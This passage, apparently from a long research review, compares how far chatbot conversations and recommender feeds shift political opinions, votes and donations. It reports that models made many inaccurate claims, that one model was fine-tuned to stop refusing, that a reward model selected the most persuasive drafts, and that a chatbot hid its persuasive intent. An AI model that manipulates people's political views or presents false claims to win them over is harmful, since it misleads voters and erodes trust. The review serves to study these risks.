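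This is stronger evidence than a change in a rating, since people gave up real money. But the amount was small, they had only just received it, and few people oppose Save the Children. Persuading someone to donate 15p more of a bonus is very different from changing their vote.

### Several months later

In September 2026, the researchers surveyed the participants again. The AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 scale points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4. About 15% of the AI's effect and 5% of the humans' effect therefore remained, and the AI's lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. The follow-up typically came ten months after the first two experiments and five months after the third. The researchers had not registered this analysis in advance, and people who answer a survey months later may differ from those who don't.

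Participants in the charity experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after their conversation, and the researchers found no remaining effect on how much they gave. A conversation that leads to an immediate action, such as the original donation, can still have a lasting result even if the change in attitude soon fades.

### Why beating a person doesn't settle the comparison with recommenders

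Judging by these experiments, one conversation with a current model will probably change the mind of someone like the participants more than one conversation with a person would. This can help a campaign choose between canvassers and chatbots, but it doesn't give the effect on a whole population.

The effect on a population also depends on how many people have the conversation. If a chatbot moves everyone who talks to it by 13 scale points, but only one person in 100 talks to it, the average shift across the population is 0.13 points. A recommender that moved everyone in that population by half a point would have nearly four times the effect. Hackenburg and colleagues note that exposure to online content varies far more than the content's persuasiveness. They also say that 14 minutes of conversation would be hard to reproduce without paying people.

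The gain from an AI conversation also depends on what it replaces. The gain is the full effect of about 13 points if the conversation would not otherwise have happened, but only the AI's 5.9-point lead over a canvasser if a canvasser would have had it instead. If two opposing campaigns use equally good models on the same voters, much of the effect may cancel out.

A recommender doesn't write arguments, so it has no obvious place in the ranking. The nearest equivalent test would compare a recommender with human editors choosing posts for the same users. The feed experiments compared algorithms with chronological feeds or other algorithms, so they don't show whether a recommender influences people more than a human editor would.

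## How far do political conversations with a model move opinions and votes?

Voters already hear many arguments about candidates and policies, so a conversation about politics has more competition than one about a quiz question. Two papers published in 2025 measured the effects of such conversations. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had models campaign for candidates around three national elections. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 models argue over 707 British political issues to find out what makes a model persuasive.

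### Campaigning for a candidate

In the US experiment, 2,306 Americans rated their preference between the 2024 presidential candidates on a scale from 0 (Kamala Harris) to 100 (Donald Trump). Each then exchanged three rounds of messages with a model over about eight minutes and gave a new rating. The experiment randomly assigned each participant to a model that promoted Harris or Trump, and to a conversation about either the policy issue or the personal quality that mattered most to them. The model was instructed to make respectful, fact-based arguments. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025).

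Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada (Mark Carney against Pierre Poilievre) and Poland (Rafał Trzaskowski against Karol Nawrocki). The table shows the gap between people who talked to a model promoting one candidate and people who talked to a model promoting the other. The Canadian and Polish figures come from the standard version of the conversation, which only some participants had.

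| Election | Participants | Gap in candidate preference (scale points) | Gap in the share choosing each candidate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,306 | 2.9 (2.0 to 3.7) | Harris 3.1, Trump 2.2 |
| Canada | 1,530 | 10.0 (7.5 to 12.6) | Carney 8.4, Poilievre 9.8 |
| Poland | 2,118 | 9.9 (6.7 to 13.2) | Trzaskowski 9.5, Nawrocki 6.3 |

These gaps are between groups that talked to opposing models, because the election experiments had no neutral control group. If the two models in the US experiment were equally persuasive, each moved people by about 1.4 points, half of the 2.9-point gap. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary published with the paper, Vargiu and Nai (2025) describe a conversation as raising support for a candidate by around 2 to 3 points. That range is closer to the gap between the groups than to the average effect of one conversation.

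Vargiu and Nai note that the models did better at winning over their candidate's opponents than at strengthening existing support. This is partly because a Trump supporter who starts at 97 can move only three points further towards Trump. People's starting preference also affected the gap between the two American models. The regression results imply a gap of about 3.7 points for someone who started one SD closer to Trump than average, and 2.1 points for someone one SD closer to Harris. In Canada and Poland, starting preference did not significantly affect the gap.

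The American gap was much smaller than the other two partly because of the subject of the conversation. The US gap was roughly 3.8 points when the conversation was about policy and 2 points when it was about personality, and the standard conversations in Canada and Poland were about policy. Even the US policy gap was much smaller than the Canadian and Polish gaps. One of the paper's referees points out in the published peer review file, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, that presidential nominees are among the best-known people in politics and that Trump is famous for inspiring strong opinions. Canadians and Poles may have had more to learn about their candidates.

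An experiment in Massachusetts fits this explanation. In the week before the November 2024 election, about 500 people discussed a ballot proposal to legalize psychedelic drugs, a subject few voters had probably thought about for long. People with strong views either talked to a model that argued against their position or were in a control group. The model raised support among strong opponents by 14.8 points (6.0 to 23.7) and lowered it among strong supporters by 5.6 points (2.3 to 8.9). Everyone else talked to a model that argued for or against the proposal, and the gap in support between those two groups was 22.7 points (17.0 to 28.5). The intervals are wide because each group was small. For example, there were only 99 strong opponents. The effect was fairly specific to psychedelics. Strong opponents became somewhat more favourable to legalizing drugs in general, but their views on cannabis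 did not detectably change.

### Did people plan to vote differently?

Lin and colleagues asked people before and after the conversation whom they would vote for if the election were that day. In the United States, the share choosing Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points among people who talked to the pro-Harris model, and the share choosing Trump rose by 1.4 points among those who talked to the pro-Trump model. In Canada, the increases were 5.0 points for Carney and 7.2 points for Poilievre.

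Poland elects its president in two rounds. The effects were larger when the researchers asked about a second round between Trzaskowski and Nawrocki, with a gap of 11.4 percentage points for Trzaskowski (6.5 to 16.3) and 13.3 for Nawrocki (8.1 to 18.4). The US and second-round analyses were exploratory, meaning the researchers had not planned them in advance.

In the US experiment, the model also had instructions to encourage its own candidate's supporters to vote and to discourage the other side's. Encouragement had a small effect. On a 0–100 scale of how likely they were to vote, supporters of each candidate finished about 2 points higher after talking to their own side's model than after talking to the other side's. Many people had already put their chance of voting at 100, so their scores could not rise. Discouragement had no detectable effect. In Canada, neither candidate's supporters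 became significantly more likely to vote on average, and in Poland only Trzaskowski's did (4.4 points, 1.0 to 7.8).

All of these are statements about voting, and nobody checked what participants did on election day. There is some reason to doubt that stated opinions are a good guide to behaviour. The petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues found sizable effects on behaviour. But a later paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which is the revised version of the study of debaters and canvassers, summarises those experiments as evidence that a model's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated.

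The American conversations also left feelings about the parties unchanged. Warmth towards Democrats differed by 0.0 scale points (−1.0 to 0.9) depending on which candidate the model promoted, and warmth towards Republicans differed by 0.3 (−0.6 to 1.2). Most of the feed experiments measured feelings of this kind and also found little or no change. Conversations in Canada did shift party feelings, by 2.2 points for the Liberals and 3.9 for the Conservatives, so the American result may reflect American partisanship more than a limit on what chatbots can do.

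### The comparison with political advertising

Lin and colleagues argue that the conversations they tested moved candidate preferences further than video advertisements usually do. They compare their results with a series of experiments on campaign advertisements by Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), which found small average effects. Vargiu and Nai agree that an effect of 2 to 3 points is larger than the average advertisement's, and say a realistic estimate of advertising's effect on vote choice is less than one percentage point.

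Because these figures come from American campaigns, the US experiment is the right one to compare with them. Advertising experiments normally compare people who saw the advertisement with people who saw something unrelated, so the 2.9-point gap between two opposing models overstates the chatbots' effect. Half of it, 1.4 points, is a fairer figure. The before-and-after changes in vote choice, 2.1 and 1.4 percentage points, are also fairer than the gaps of 3.1 and 2.2, although without a control group they may include some random movement. On these figures, one conversation still had a larger effect than the advertising estimate of less than one point. If the typical effect of advertising is, say, half a point to a point, the advantage was between 0.4 and 1.6 points.

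The conversation also took about eight minutes, many times the length of a typical television advertisement. A campaign can show one voter dozens of advertisements but might struggle to get that voter into one such conversation. The comparison is of one conversation with one advertisement, so a campaign would also want to know the effect per minute of attention or per pound spent.

One referee also questioned whether a 2–3 point shift on a 100-point scale would matter in a presidential election full of competing messages, and asked the researchers to soften the phrase "meaningfully more persuasive than traditional ads". The same referee objected that the paper tested dozens of outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, and thought that a correction would bring the effects closer to those of human campaigning. Such a correction makes it harder for a result to count as significant,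 but it does not shrink the effect. The final supplement includes corrected values, and the main effect on candidate preference remains clearly significant.

In their signed referee report, Vargiu and Nai argued that advertising was the wrong comparison and that the paper should draw more on research into persuasive conversations between people. The models would look less impressive next to human persuaders, because canvassers and debaters also had sizable effects in the experiments that tested them against AI.

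### What remained after a month

Lin and colleagues surveyed the US participants again more than a month later, and 84% of them answered. The researchers compared each person's change in rating at the follow-up with their change straight after the conversation, and estimated that 34% (23% to 44%) of the initial change remained. If everyone who didn't answer had gone back to their original rating, the figure would be 25%.

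This method does not compare the two randomly assigned groups, so errors in the ratings can look like lasting persuasion. Suppose someone whose real preference is 60 carelessly enters 55 at the start, then enters 60 after the conversation and again a month later. The method counts a 5-point shift that lasted in full, although the person's opinion never moved. Lin and colleagues adjust for the starting rating, but this removes only part of the problem. They defend the method with simulations, but those assume that the first two ratings contain no such errors.

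Comparing the groups directly avoids this difficulty. At the follow-up, the gap in candidate preference was 26% of the original, or about 0.75 points, and was not significantly different from zero. As Lin and colleagues note, a sample of this size would often miss an effect that small. The share choosing Harris was still 3.0 percentage points higher among people who had talked to the pro-Harris model (0.4 to 5.5), but the estimated gap in the share choosing Trump was 0.0 (−2.6 to 2.6). "About a third" is therefore a reasonable guess for how much of the effect lasted in the US experiment, but it is much more uncertain than the interval of 23% to 44% suggests.

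The British evidence is firmer. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' first experiment retained 36% of the effect of their first conversation and 42% of the effect of their second. The immediate effect was about 9 points, so a shift of 3 to 4 points remained.

In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, which had the longest follow-up, about 15% of the AI's effect remained after a median of ten months. That was 1.9 points (interval 0.4 to 3.3), so the lasting effect was probably real but may have been very small. If political persuasion lost 60% of its strength every month, only 0.01% would remain after ten months. Together, the two British results therefore suggest that most of the loss comes early and a small part of the shift lasts much longer, though they involved different models and issues. Hackenburg and colleagues add that a shift still present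 months later is hard to explain as people giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

Political persuasion fades much faster than the effect in the original conspiracy experiment, where belief did not detectably rebound for two months. The fading is closer to that seen with antisemitic conspiracy theories, where about half of the effect remained after five weeks.

### Is a conversation better than a leaflet?

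Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom and more than 91,000 persuasive conversations. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes, although participants could stop after two turns and still be paid. Unlike the election experiments, the British experiments measured effects against a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

Some participants read a 200-word message written by the model instead of talking to it. GPT-4o's message moved people by 6.1 scale points, and a conversation with GPT-4o moved them by 2.9 points more. GPT-4.5's message moved people by 6.9 points, and a conversation added 3.6. The paper describes these gains as 41% and 52%. (The first would be 48% if calculated from the 6.1 points that the paper also gives.)

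A conversation is clearly more persuasive than a short text, but the 200-word text produced about two-thirds of the effect. It takes about a minute to read, so the conversation's extra eight minutes added relatively little. A longer text might have closed some of the gap, since conversations also contain many more facts.

A smaller project by Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found instead that neither interactive messages nor messages tailored to the reader were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The British experiments are better evidence on whether interaction helps, because they were large enough to detect a difference of 3 points. But both projects found that a plain message from a model persuades people to a useful degree.

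### What makes a model more persuasive?

Hackenburg and colleagues varied the models' size, training and instructions. The models ranged from one small enough to run on a laptop to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were among the most capable available in May 2025. For each change, the table shows the effect of a conversation without it and how much the change added.

| Change | Gain (scale points) | Effect without it |
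|---|---|---|
| Ten times the training computation | 1.59 (1.07 to 2.13) | 10.6 |
| Reward model choosing replies, open models | 2.32 | 7.3 |
| Reward model choosing replies, companies' own models | 0.63 | 9.8 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations, open models | 0.26 (not significant) | 7.3 |
| Instruction to provide information | 2.29 (1.84 to 2.75) | 8.3 |
| Personalization | 0.43 (0.22 to 0.64) | 8.5 |

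The first row describes returns to scale, where scale means the amount of computation used to train the model. The relationship is logarithmic, so each tenfold increase adds the same number of points:

gain = 1.59 × log₁₀(new computation / old computation)

A model with 100 times the computation of the largest ones in the study would therefore be about 3.2 points more persuasive. That is less than the 3.5 points GPT-4o gained between its August 2024 and March 2025 versions, which are thought to be the same size. The later version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which are probably much larger. OpenAI changed the post-training between the two versions but has not said how.

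Persuasiveness rose most reliably with scale among open models that the researchers had all post-trained in the same way, by 1.83 points for each tenfold increase. Among models that companies had post-trained themselves, the estimated gain was only 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. Companies do not publish the size of many of these models, so those sizes are estimates. A new commercial model's persuasiveness is therefore difficult to predict from its size alone.

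Personalization had the smallest significant effect. The researchers gave models a person's starting opinion and reasons for it, and in some versions trained them on details such as age and party, but no version added more than a point. In Poland, Lin and colleagues found that removing personalization reduced the gap by 1.6 points, which was not significant (−6.0 to 2.9). The main evidence that personal data matters a great deal is still Salvi's debates, in which GPT-4 reliably outperformed people only when it had its opponent's personal data.

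### How the reward model chooses a reply

The researchers trained the reward model, a version of GPT-4o, on 56,283 earlier conversations for which they knew how far each participant's beliefs had moved. It predicted how much a reply would change a participant's beliefs, given the conversation so far. At each turn, it scored at least twelve drafts from the conversing model, and the participant saw only the top-scoring one.

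Suppose a participant objects that a tax on sugary drinks would hurt poor families. One draft reply might give figures on who would benefit from lower rates of diabetes, while another might tell a story about a single family. If the reward model predicts a rise of 1.2 points from the first and 0.5 from the second, the participant sees the first draft. The gain comes entirely from this selection, which doesn't change the model that writes the drafts.

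This method raised the effect of Llama 3.1-8B, a very small open model that many people could run at home, from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o (Hackenburg and colleagues). A campaign or a foreign government would not need a company's permission to do the same. The method helped companies' own models much less. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more uniform drafts, leaving the reward model less to choose between. They also note that every set of drafts came from a single instruction, and that a wider range of drafts might work better.

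Fine-tuning the talking model itself on successful conversations made no significant difference. But Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, found that fine-tuning can help. They started with a version of Llama 3.1-8B that had already been trained on conspiracy websites to stop it refusing requests. A second stage of training, on persuasive arguments, increased attitude change by 0.30 SD. A third stage, which trained the model to prefer the more persuasive of two arguments, added only 0.03 SD.

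Their 835 participants read texts instead of talking with a model, and the model they started from probably wasn't very persuasive, which left more room for fine-tuning to improve it. They also found no difference between texts by GPT-4 and a neutral text. This is surprising because static messages had effects of 6 to 7 points in the British experiments, but with about 170 people per group, the study could have missed a modest effect.

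### Packing a conversation with facts

Hackenburg and colleagues tested eight sets of instructions. In the basic set, they told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. In others, they asked for storytelling, moral reframing (presenting a policy in terms of the listener's own values) or deep canvassing (which relies on listening and exchanging personal experiences). The most effective instruction was to provide facts and evidence, which raised the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, a gain of 27%. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the basic instruction.

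The instructions that led models to make the most fact-checkable claims also tended to make them the most persuasive. Each additional claim in a conversation was associated with an extra 0.30 points of persuasion (0.23 to 0.38). Across all conditions in the three experiments, information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness, and for 75% among companies' own models.

These are correlations between conditions, and an instruction to give facts changes more than the number of facts. It might also make a model sound more expert. Lin and colleagues tested the role of facts more directly in the Canadian and Polish experiments by randomly assigning some conversations to a model that had to avoid facts and evidence. This restriction cut the gap in candidate preference by more than half, from 10.0 to about 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to about 2.2 in Poland.

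The number of facts explains only part of the reward model's effect. The reward model added 2.32 points, but it increased the number of claims made by open models by only 1.15 per conversation, which would add about 0.35 points at 0.30 points per claim. It must mostly have chosen replies that were better in some other way, perhaps because their facts were more relevant to what the participant had just said.

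Facts may also matter only for changing opinions. In the petition experiments, according to the later paper on expert persuaders, conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to act. A campaign seeking signatures or votes might therefore need a different approach from one seeking better poll numbers.

### The cost in accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). Overall, it rated 81% of the claims as accurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate:

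- The instruction to provide information reduced the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62% for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, and from 70% to 56% for GPT-4.5 in one of the experiments.
- The March 2025 version of GPT-4o, which was more persuasive than its predecessor, had an accuracy rate about 12.5 percentage points lower.
- The reward model reduced the accuracy of open models by 2.2 percentage points, whereas fine-tuning, which did not make them more persuasive, improved it by 4.9.

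There are two possible explanations. False claims may persuade people better than true ones, perhaps because a model can invent a statistic that fits its argument. Or a model that has to produce 25 claims in nine minutes may run out of accurate ones, so the errors are a by-product of making so many claims. Hackenburg and colleagues favour the second explanation. When they told Llama 3.1-405B to use made-up information in one version of the experiment, the share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but persuasion did not increase (−0.7 points, not significant). Conditions with more false claims also did not persuade better than others with the same total number of claims.

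The first piece of evidence is weaker than it sounds, because an increase of 2.5 percentage points in false claims would hardly affect persuasion even if each falsehood were highly effective. The second covers many more conversations but is correlational. The later experiments with debaters and canvassers support the second, since accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Participants in those experiments also seemed unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Their sense that a partner had lied or made things up was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate.

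On ordinary policy questions, false claims seem to persuade about as well as true ones, so a persuader with enough true claims doesn't need false ones. That may not apply when the position itself is false. GPT-4o became about two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories when it had to stick to accurate claims, presumably because few facts supported them.

The models also made inaccurate claims in the election experiments, although their prompts included an instruction to be truthful. In all three countries, models promoting the more right-wing candidate made more of these claims. Another AI system, from Perplexity, rated the claims' accuracy, and examples in the supplement suggest that it sometimes treated one-sidedness as inaccuracy. It gave 0 out of 100 to a passage praising Harris for her openness, partly because it was "subjective and heavily biased". It also gave 0 to a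 similar passage about Trump's integrity, so this problem may not explain the difference between the two sides. Lin and colleagues also had a politically balanced group of people check a sample of the claims.

### Using everything at once

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a campaign combining the best model, instruction, training and personal data could achieve an average effect of 15.9 scale points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition they tested. Among people who initially disagreed with the position, the estimate was 26.1 points, compared with 15.2. A larger effect is to be expected among opponents because they have further to move.

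The researchers used one part of the data to identify the most persuasive conditions and a separate part to measure how persuasive they were. Using the same data for both would have exaggerated the figure, because some of the top conditions will have done well by luck. That luck had no reason to carry over to the second part, so 15.9 is a fair estimate for the models and issues in the study. It describes only the best combinations tested, however, and a determined campaign might achieve more.

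In these conditions, the models made 22.5 fact-checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% on average. That works out to nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation, instead of about one.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. The experiments with debaters and canvassers used some newer ones, without a reward model. In the first two of those experiments, AI moved opinions by 13.9 points on average. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group of humans.

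The 13.9-point effect is larger than the 11.8 points of the best ordinary model in the 2025 experiments, but this doesn't prove that newer models are more persuasive, because the conversations were longer and covered only the ten issues that the debaters had chosen. The models also made about 37 claims per conversation, far more than the 22.5 in the best 2025 conditions, but had a smaller effect than the 15.9 points in those conditions. Each extra fact may therefore persuade less as the number of facts grows, which would limit how much more persuasive models can become by adding more.

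## How do the effects compare on one scale?

Dialogue experiments mostly report effects in scale points, while feed experiments mostly report them in standard deviations. Dividing a shift in scale points by the standard deviation of people's opinions converts it to the second unit. The result depends on that standard deviation, which is an assumption for many of the dialogue experiments below.

### One conversion in full

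Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people a month after they had talked to GPT-4o about a British policy. They calculated both the immediate and the later effect only from people who came back, so dropouts do not distort the comparison. A first conversation moved opinions by 8.80 scale points immediately (95% confidence interval 8.03 to 9.57), and 3.17 points remained after a month (2.14 to 4.19). A second conversation moved them by 8.99 points (8.42 to 9.55), and 3.75 remained (2.88 to 4.62).

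The next step is to choose an SD. If answers are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the SD is about 29. If half the people answer 20 and half answer 80, it is 30. The SD is smaller when answers are close together and larger when they cluster near the two ends, up to a maximum of 50. For a contested policy, 30 is a reasonable guess and 25 to 35 is a plausible range. The table shows the four effects divided by each of these SDs.

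| | SD of 25 | SD of 30 | SD of 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First conversation, at once | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| First conversation, after a month | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Second conversation, at once | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Second conversation, after a month | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.11 |

Switching on X's algorithm for seven weeks moved opinions by 0.12 SD. Gauthier and colleagues surveyed people while they were still using the algorithmic feed. With an SD of 30, the effect of one conversation was nearly two and a half times as large as the algorithm's at first, and about the same size a month later.

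The finding that the conversation had the larger immediate effect hardly depends on the assumed SD. Its 8.8-point effect would equal the 0.12 SD effect on X only if the SD were above 70, which is impossible on a 0–100 scale. If the true effect on X was 0.21 SD, the top of its confidence interval, the conversation still had the larger immediate effect unless the SD was above about 42.

The second half is much less certain. The conversation's effect after a month equals the X effect if the SD is about 26 (for the first conversation) or 31 (for the second), and would be the larger of the two if the SD were smaller. The confidence intervals also overlap heavily, so the two effects are best treated as indistinguishable.

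The X figure comes from an index of many questions. Combining questions usually reduces noise, which can make an effect larger when it is measured in SDs. But the effects on separate topics were similar: 0.11 SD for policy priorities, 0.08 for the Trump investigations and 0.12 for the war in Ukraine.

### The main results side by side

The next table applies the same method to the main experiments. Effects marked ≈ are conversions from an assumed SD, and the brackets show how far they change over a range of SDs:

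- 30 for British policy opinions (range 25 to 35)
- 40 for candidate ratings, because many voters sit near one end of the scale (30 to 45)
- 25 for conspiracy beliefs and for warmth towards a party (20 to 30).

The other figures in that column are in the researchers' own SDs, except for petition signing, which is explained below. "First effect" means the effect measured straight after a conversation or text. For feeds, it means the effect measured in the last survey while the feed was changed, or the day after in the trial by Piccardi and colleagues.

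| Treatment | Exposure | Outcome | First effect | In SDs | Follow-up after treatment | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three feed changes at Meta, Guess, Nyhan and colleagues | Up to 3 months | Affective polarization | Not significant | Under 0.03 | None | – |
| X algorithm switched on, Gauthier and colleagues | 7 weeks | Policy and news opinions | 4.7 to 7.4 percentage points | 0.12 | None | – |
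| X algorithm switched off, Gauthier and colleagues | 7 weeks | Policy and news opinions | Not significant | 0.02 | None | – |
| Fewer hostile posts on X, Piccardi and colleagues | 1 week | Warmth towards the other party | 2.1 degrees | ≈0.08 (0.07 to 0.11) | None | – |
| Five new rankings, Stray and colleagues | Several months | Affective polarization | 1.5 degrees | 0.03 | None | – |
| Offer of opposing news outlets, Levy | 2 months | Affective polarization | – | 0.03 | None | – |
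| First conversation with GPT-4o, Hackenburg and colleagues | 9 minutes | Policy opinion | 8.8 scale points | ≈0.29 (0.25 to 0.35) | 1 month | 36% |
| 200-word text by GPT-4o, Hackenburg and colleagues | 1 minute | Policy opinion | 6.1 scale points | ≈0.20 (0.17 to 0.24) | 1 month | 50% |
| AI in the contest with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues | 14 minutes | Policy opinion | 12.9 scale points | ≈0.43 (0.37 to 0.52) | 10 months | 14% |
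| Conversation about a petition, Hackenburg and colleagues | One conversation | Support for the petition | – | 0.15 | None | – |
| Conversation about a petition, Hackenburg and colleagues | One conversation | Signing it | Over 10 percentage points | At least 0.20 | None | – |
| US candidates, Lin and colleagues | 8 minutes | Candidate preference | 1.4 scale points (half the gap) | ≈0.04 (0.03 to 0.05) | Over a month | 26% to 34% |
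| Canadian candidates, Lin and colleagues | One conversation | Candidate preference | 5.0 scale points (half the gap) | ≈0.13 (0.11 to 0.17) | None | – |
| Conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues | 8 minutes | Belief | 16.8 scale points | ≈0.67 (0.56 to 0.84) | 2 months | About 100% |
| Antisemitic theories, Rabb and colleagues | One conversation | Belief | 13.1 scale points | ≈0.52 (0.44 to 0.66) | 5 weeks | 49% |

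Most of the conversations had a larger initial effect than any of the feed changes. The exception is the US presidential election, where a conversation moved candidate preference by about 0.04 SD, a third of the effect of X's algorithm on opinions about policy and current events. The dialogue effects in the table differ by a factor of more than 15, depending largely on the subject, so it would be misleading to say that dialogue is a fixed number of times more persuasive than a feed.

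Vote choice gives a check on the election figures that doesn't require guessing the SD of a 0–100 scale. The SD of a yes-or-no outcome is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of people who say yes, and it lies between 0.46 and 0.50 for any share from 30% to 70%. In the US experiment, the shares choosing Harris and Trump rose by 2.1 and 1.4 percentage points after a conversation with the model arguing for that candidate, or about 0.04 and 0.03 SD. These effects are close to the figure from candidate ratings. The Canadian changes of 5.0 and 7.2 points come to about 0.10 and 0.15 SD. All of these are before-and-after changes, with no neutral control group for comparison.

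The same formula converts the 10-percentage-point rise in petition signing to at least 0.20 SD, because the SD of a yes-or-no outcome cannot exceed 0.5. Hackenburg and colleagues reported the attitude effects in those experiments directly in SDs, as 0.15 for the petition and 0.18 for the organisation behind it. These are about half to two-thirds of the 0.29 SD from the GPT-4o conversion. Differences in the issues or the conversations might explain the gap, or the SD of 30 used for the policy opinions might be too small.

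The effect for the conspiracy experiments, in standard deviations, is smaller in the table than in the original paper because the table's figure is based on an assumed spread of belief that is wider than the spread among the believers sampled.

### How standardized effects can mislead about persistence

Most of the dialogue effects that researchers measured again later had shrunk. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) appears to be an exception. This study of about 50 people used a chatbot to try to change moral judgments, and it reports an effect of 0.18 SD immediately afterwards and 0.41 SD two weeks later.

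The averages in the paper do not support a doubling of the effect. On its index of persuasion, the gap between the moral chatbot and a neutral one was 0.107 at first and 0.128 after two weeks, but scores were also much more spread out the second time. Divided by the pooled SD of the scores, the gap fell from about 0.85 SD to 0.49 SD. The raw gap showed no sign of fading over the two weeks, which is useful evidence that the effect lasts, but the later result was only just significant (p = 0.043).

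The shares in the last column of the main table avoid this problem because they compare effects in their original units. If the SD is the same at both surveys, it cancels out of the ratio.

### The nearest thing to a direct comparison

An experiment could avoid many of these difficulties by randomly assigning some people to a conversation and others to an altered feed, then asking everyone the same questions. No published experiment seems to have done this for political opinions. The closest is *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, in which some groups only saw sponsored products placed among their options, much as in a ranked list, and others talked to a chatbot that promoted those products.

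About 61% of people chose a sponsored product when the chatbot was free to persuade them. The share was 55.5% when people were told about the promotion and the products were labelled, which was not a significant difference. It fell to 40.7% when the chatbot was instructed to hide its intent to persuade. People in the persuasion groups also valued their chosen products at least as much as people in the placement-only groups did.

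Because the kind of model and the kind of products stayed the same, the fall from 61% to about 41% shows how much the way a conversation is conducted can matter. But product choices are easier to influence than political opinions, and a single placement in a list doesn't represent weeks of browsing well. The rest of the comparison must rely on separate experiments, which differ in at least five ways.

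### Minutes of attention and weeks of browsing

A conversation with GPT-4o lasted about nine minutes, while the treatment on X lasted seven weeks. Someone who spends 15 minutes a day on X would use it for about 12 hours over that period. The table therefore greatly understates how persuasive a conversation is per minute of attention, compared with a feed.

But X's algorithm did not require 12 extra hours, because both groups in the experiment used X anyway. The algorithm changed what users saw during that time. A conversation takes time away from something else, and someone has to start it. Per *extra* minute of attention, the feed may well be more effective than a conversation, and each additional user costs the company that runs it very little to influence.

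Survey timing also favours dialogue in the table's first-effects column, because researchers usually measured a conversation's effect near its peak. Comparing the X result with a conversation's effect after a month favours the feed, because people on X were still seeing it, while people in the dialogue experiment had stopped talking to the model weeks before. A fair comparison would measure both effects a month after treatment ended, but nobody has measured that for X.

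### One argument and a mixed feed

In a dialogue experiment, the model argues for one position and participants then answer survey questions about it. A feed covers hundreds of subjects, and its posts support conflicting positions. On X, political posts made up 46.5% of the chronological feed and 50.2% of the algorithmic one. The X experiment therefore tested a modest change in the mix of posts, and the table's comparison favours dialogue in this respect.

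People read the 200-word text in the British experiments without replying, just as they read or watch most of a feed, but the text made a focused case on the exact issue in the survey. Its initial effect was 6.05 scale points, and 3.00 points (1.51 to 4.50) remained after a month. With an SD of 30, about a minute of reading therefore left an effect of 0.10 SD, close to the effect of seven weeks of X's algorithm.

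The conversation's advantage over the text also shrank over the following month, from 2.94 points to about 0.1, a decline of 2.84 points (0.47 to 5.21). The estimates are imprecise, so a small advantage may have survived. Still, much of the gap between the dialogue and feed experiments probably comes from presenting people with a one-sided case and then asking them about it. This also happens with a written message, but a recommender rarely does either.

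The comparison also depends on how many issues an effect covers. If a conversation moves opinion on one issue by 0.29 SD and leaves nine others unchanged, the average effect across the ten is about 0.03 SD. The X index covered several subjects, and a shift of 0.12 SD on all of them would be a bigger change in someone's politics than the same shift on one. Some conversations also affect related beliefs, as in the conspiracy experiments, but in Massachusetts a conversation about psychedelic drugs had no detectable effect on strong opponents' views of cannabis.

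### Policy opinions and feelings about the parties

Most of the feed rows in the table concern affective polarization, and none of the dialogue rows do. This difference also favours dialogue in the comparison, because feelings about a party build up over years and touch on people's identity, while many people have barely thought about a particular tax or regulation.

In the X experiment, the size of the effect depended on which outcome was measured. Over the same seven weeks, opinions on policy and current events shifted by 0.12 SD, while an index of partisanship and affective polarization shifted by −0.004 SD (p = 0.82). If Gauthier and colleagues had measured only that index, their experiment would have looked like another null result.

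Dialogue does not change feelings towards the parties much more than recommender algorithms do. The US election conversations changed warmth towards each party by 0.3 scale points or less. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) tested AI conversations designed to contradict what people expect of the parties, for example by having a partner from the other party agree with them. Most of the effects did not last, and the study found no long-term effect on affective polarization. Some effects on how far apart people placed the two sides on issues did persist when the partner agreed with them.

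The effects can be compared separately for feelings about political parties and for policy opinions. Changes to feeds have shifted party feelings by between zero and about 0.1 SD, and there is little sign that conversations shift them more. On policy opinions, the initial effect of a conversation was about 0.15 to 0.43 SD in the British experiments and the petition experiments. Feed changes had effects of 0.12 SD when X's algorithm was switched on, 0.02 SD when it was switched off and 0.005 SD in Levy's experiment with news outlets. Conversations have had clearly larger effects on policy opinions, but few feed experiments have measured them this way.

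### Chatbots on opposite sides

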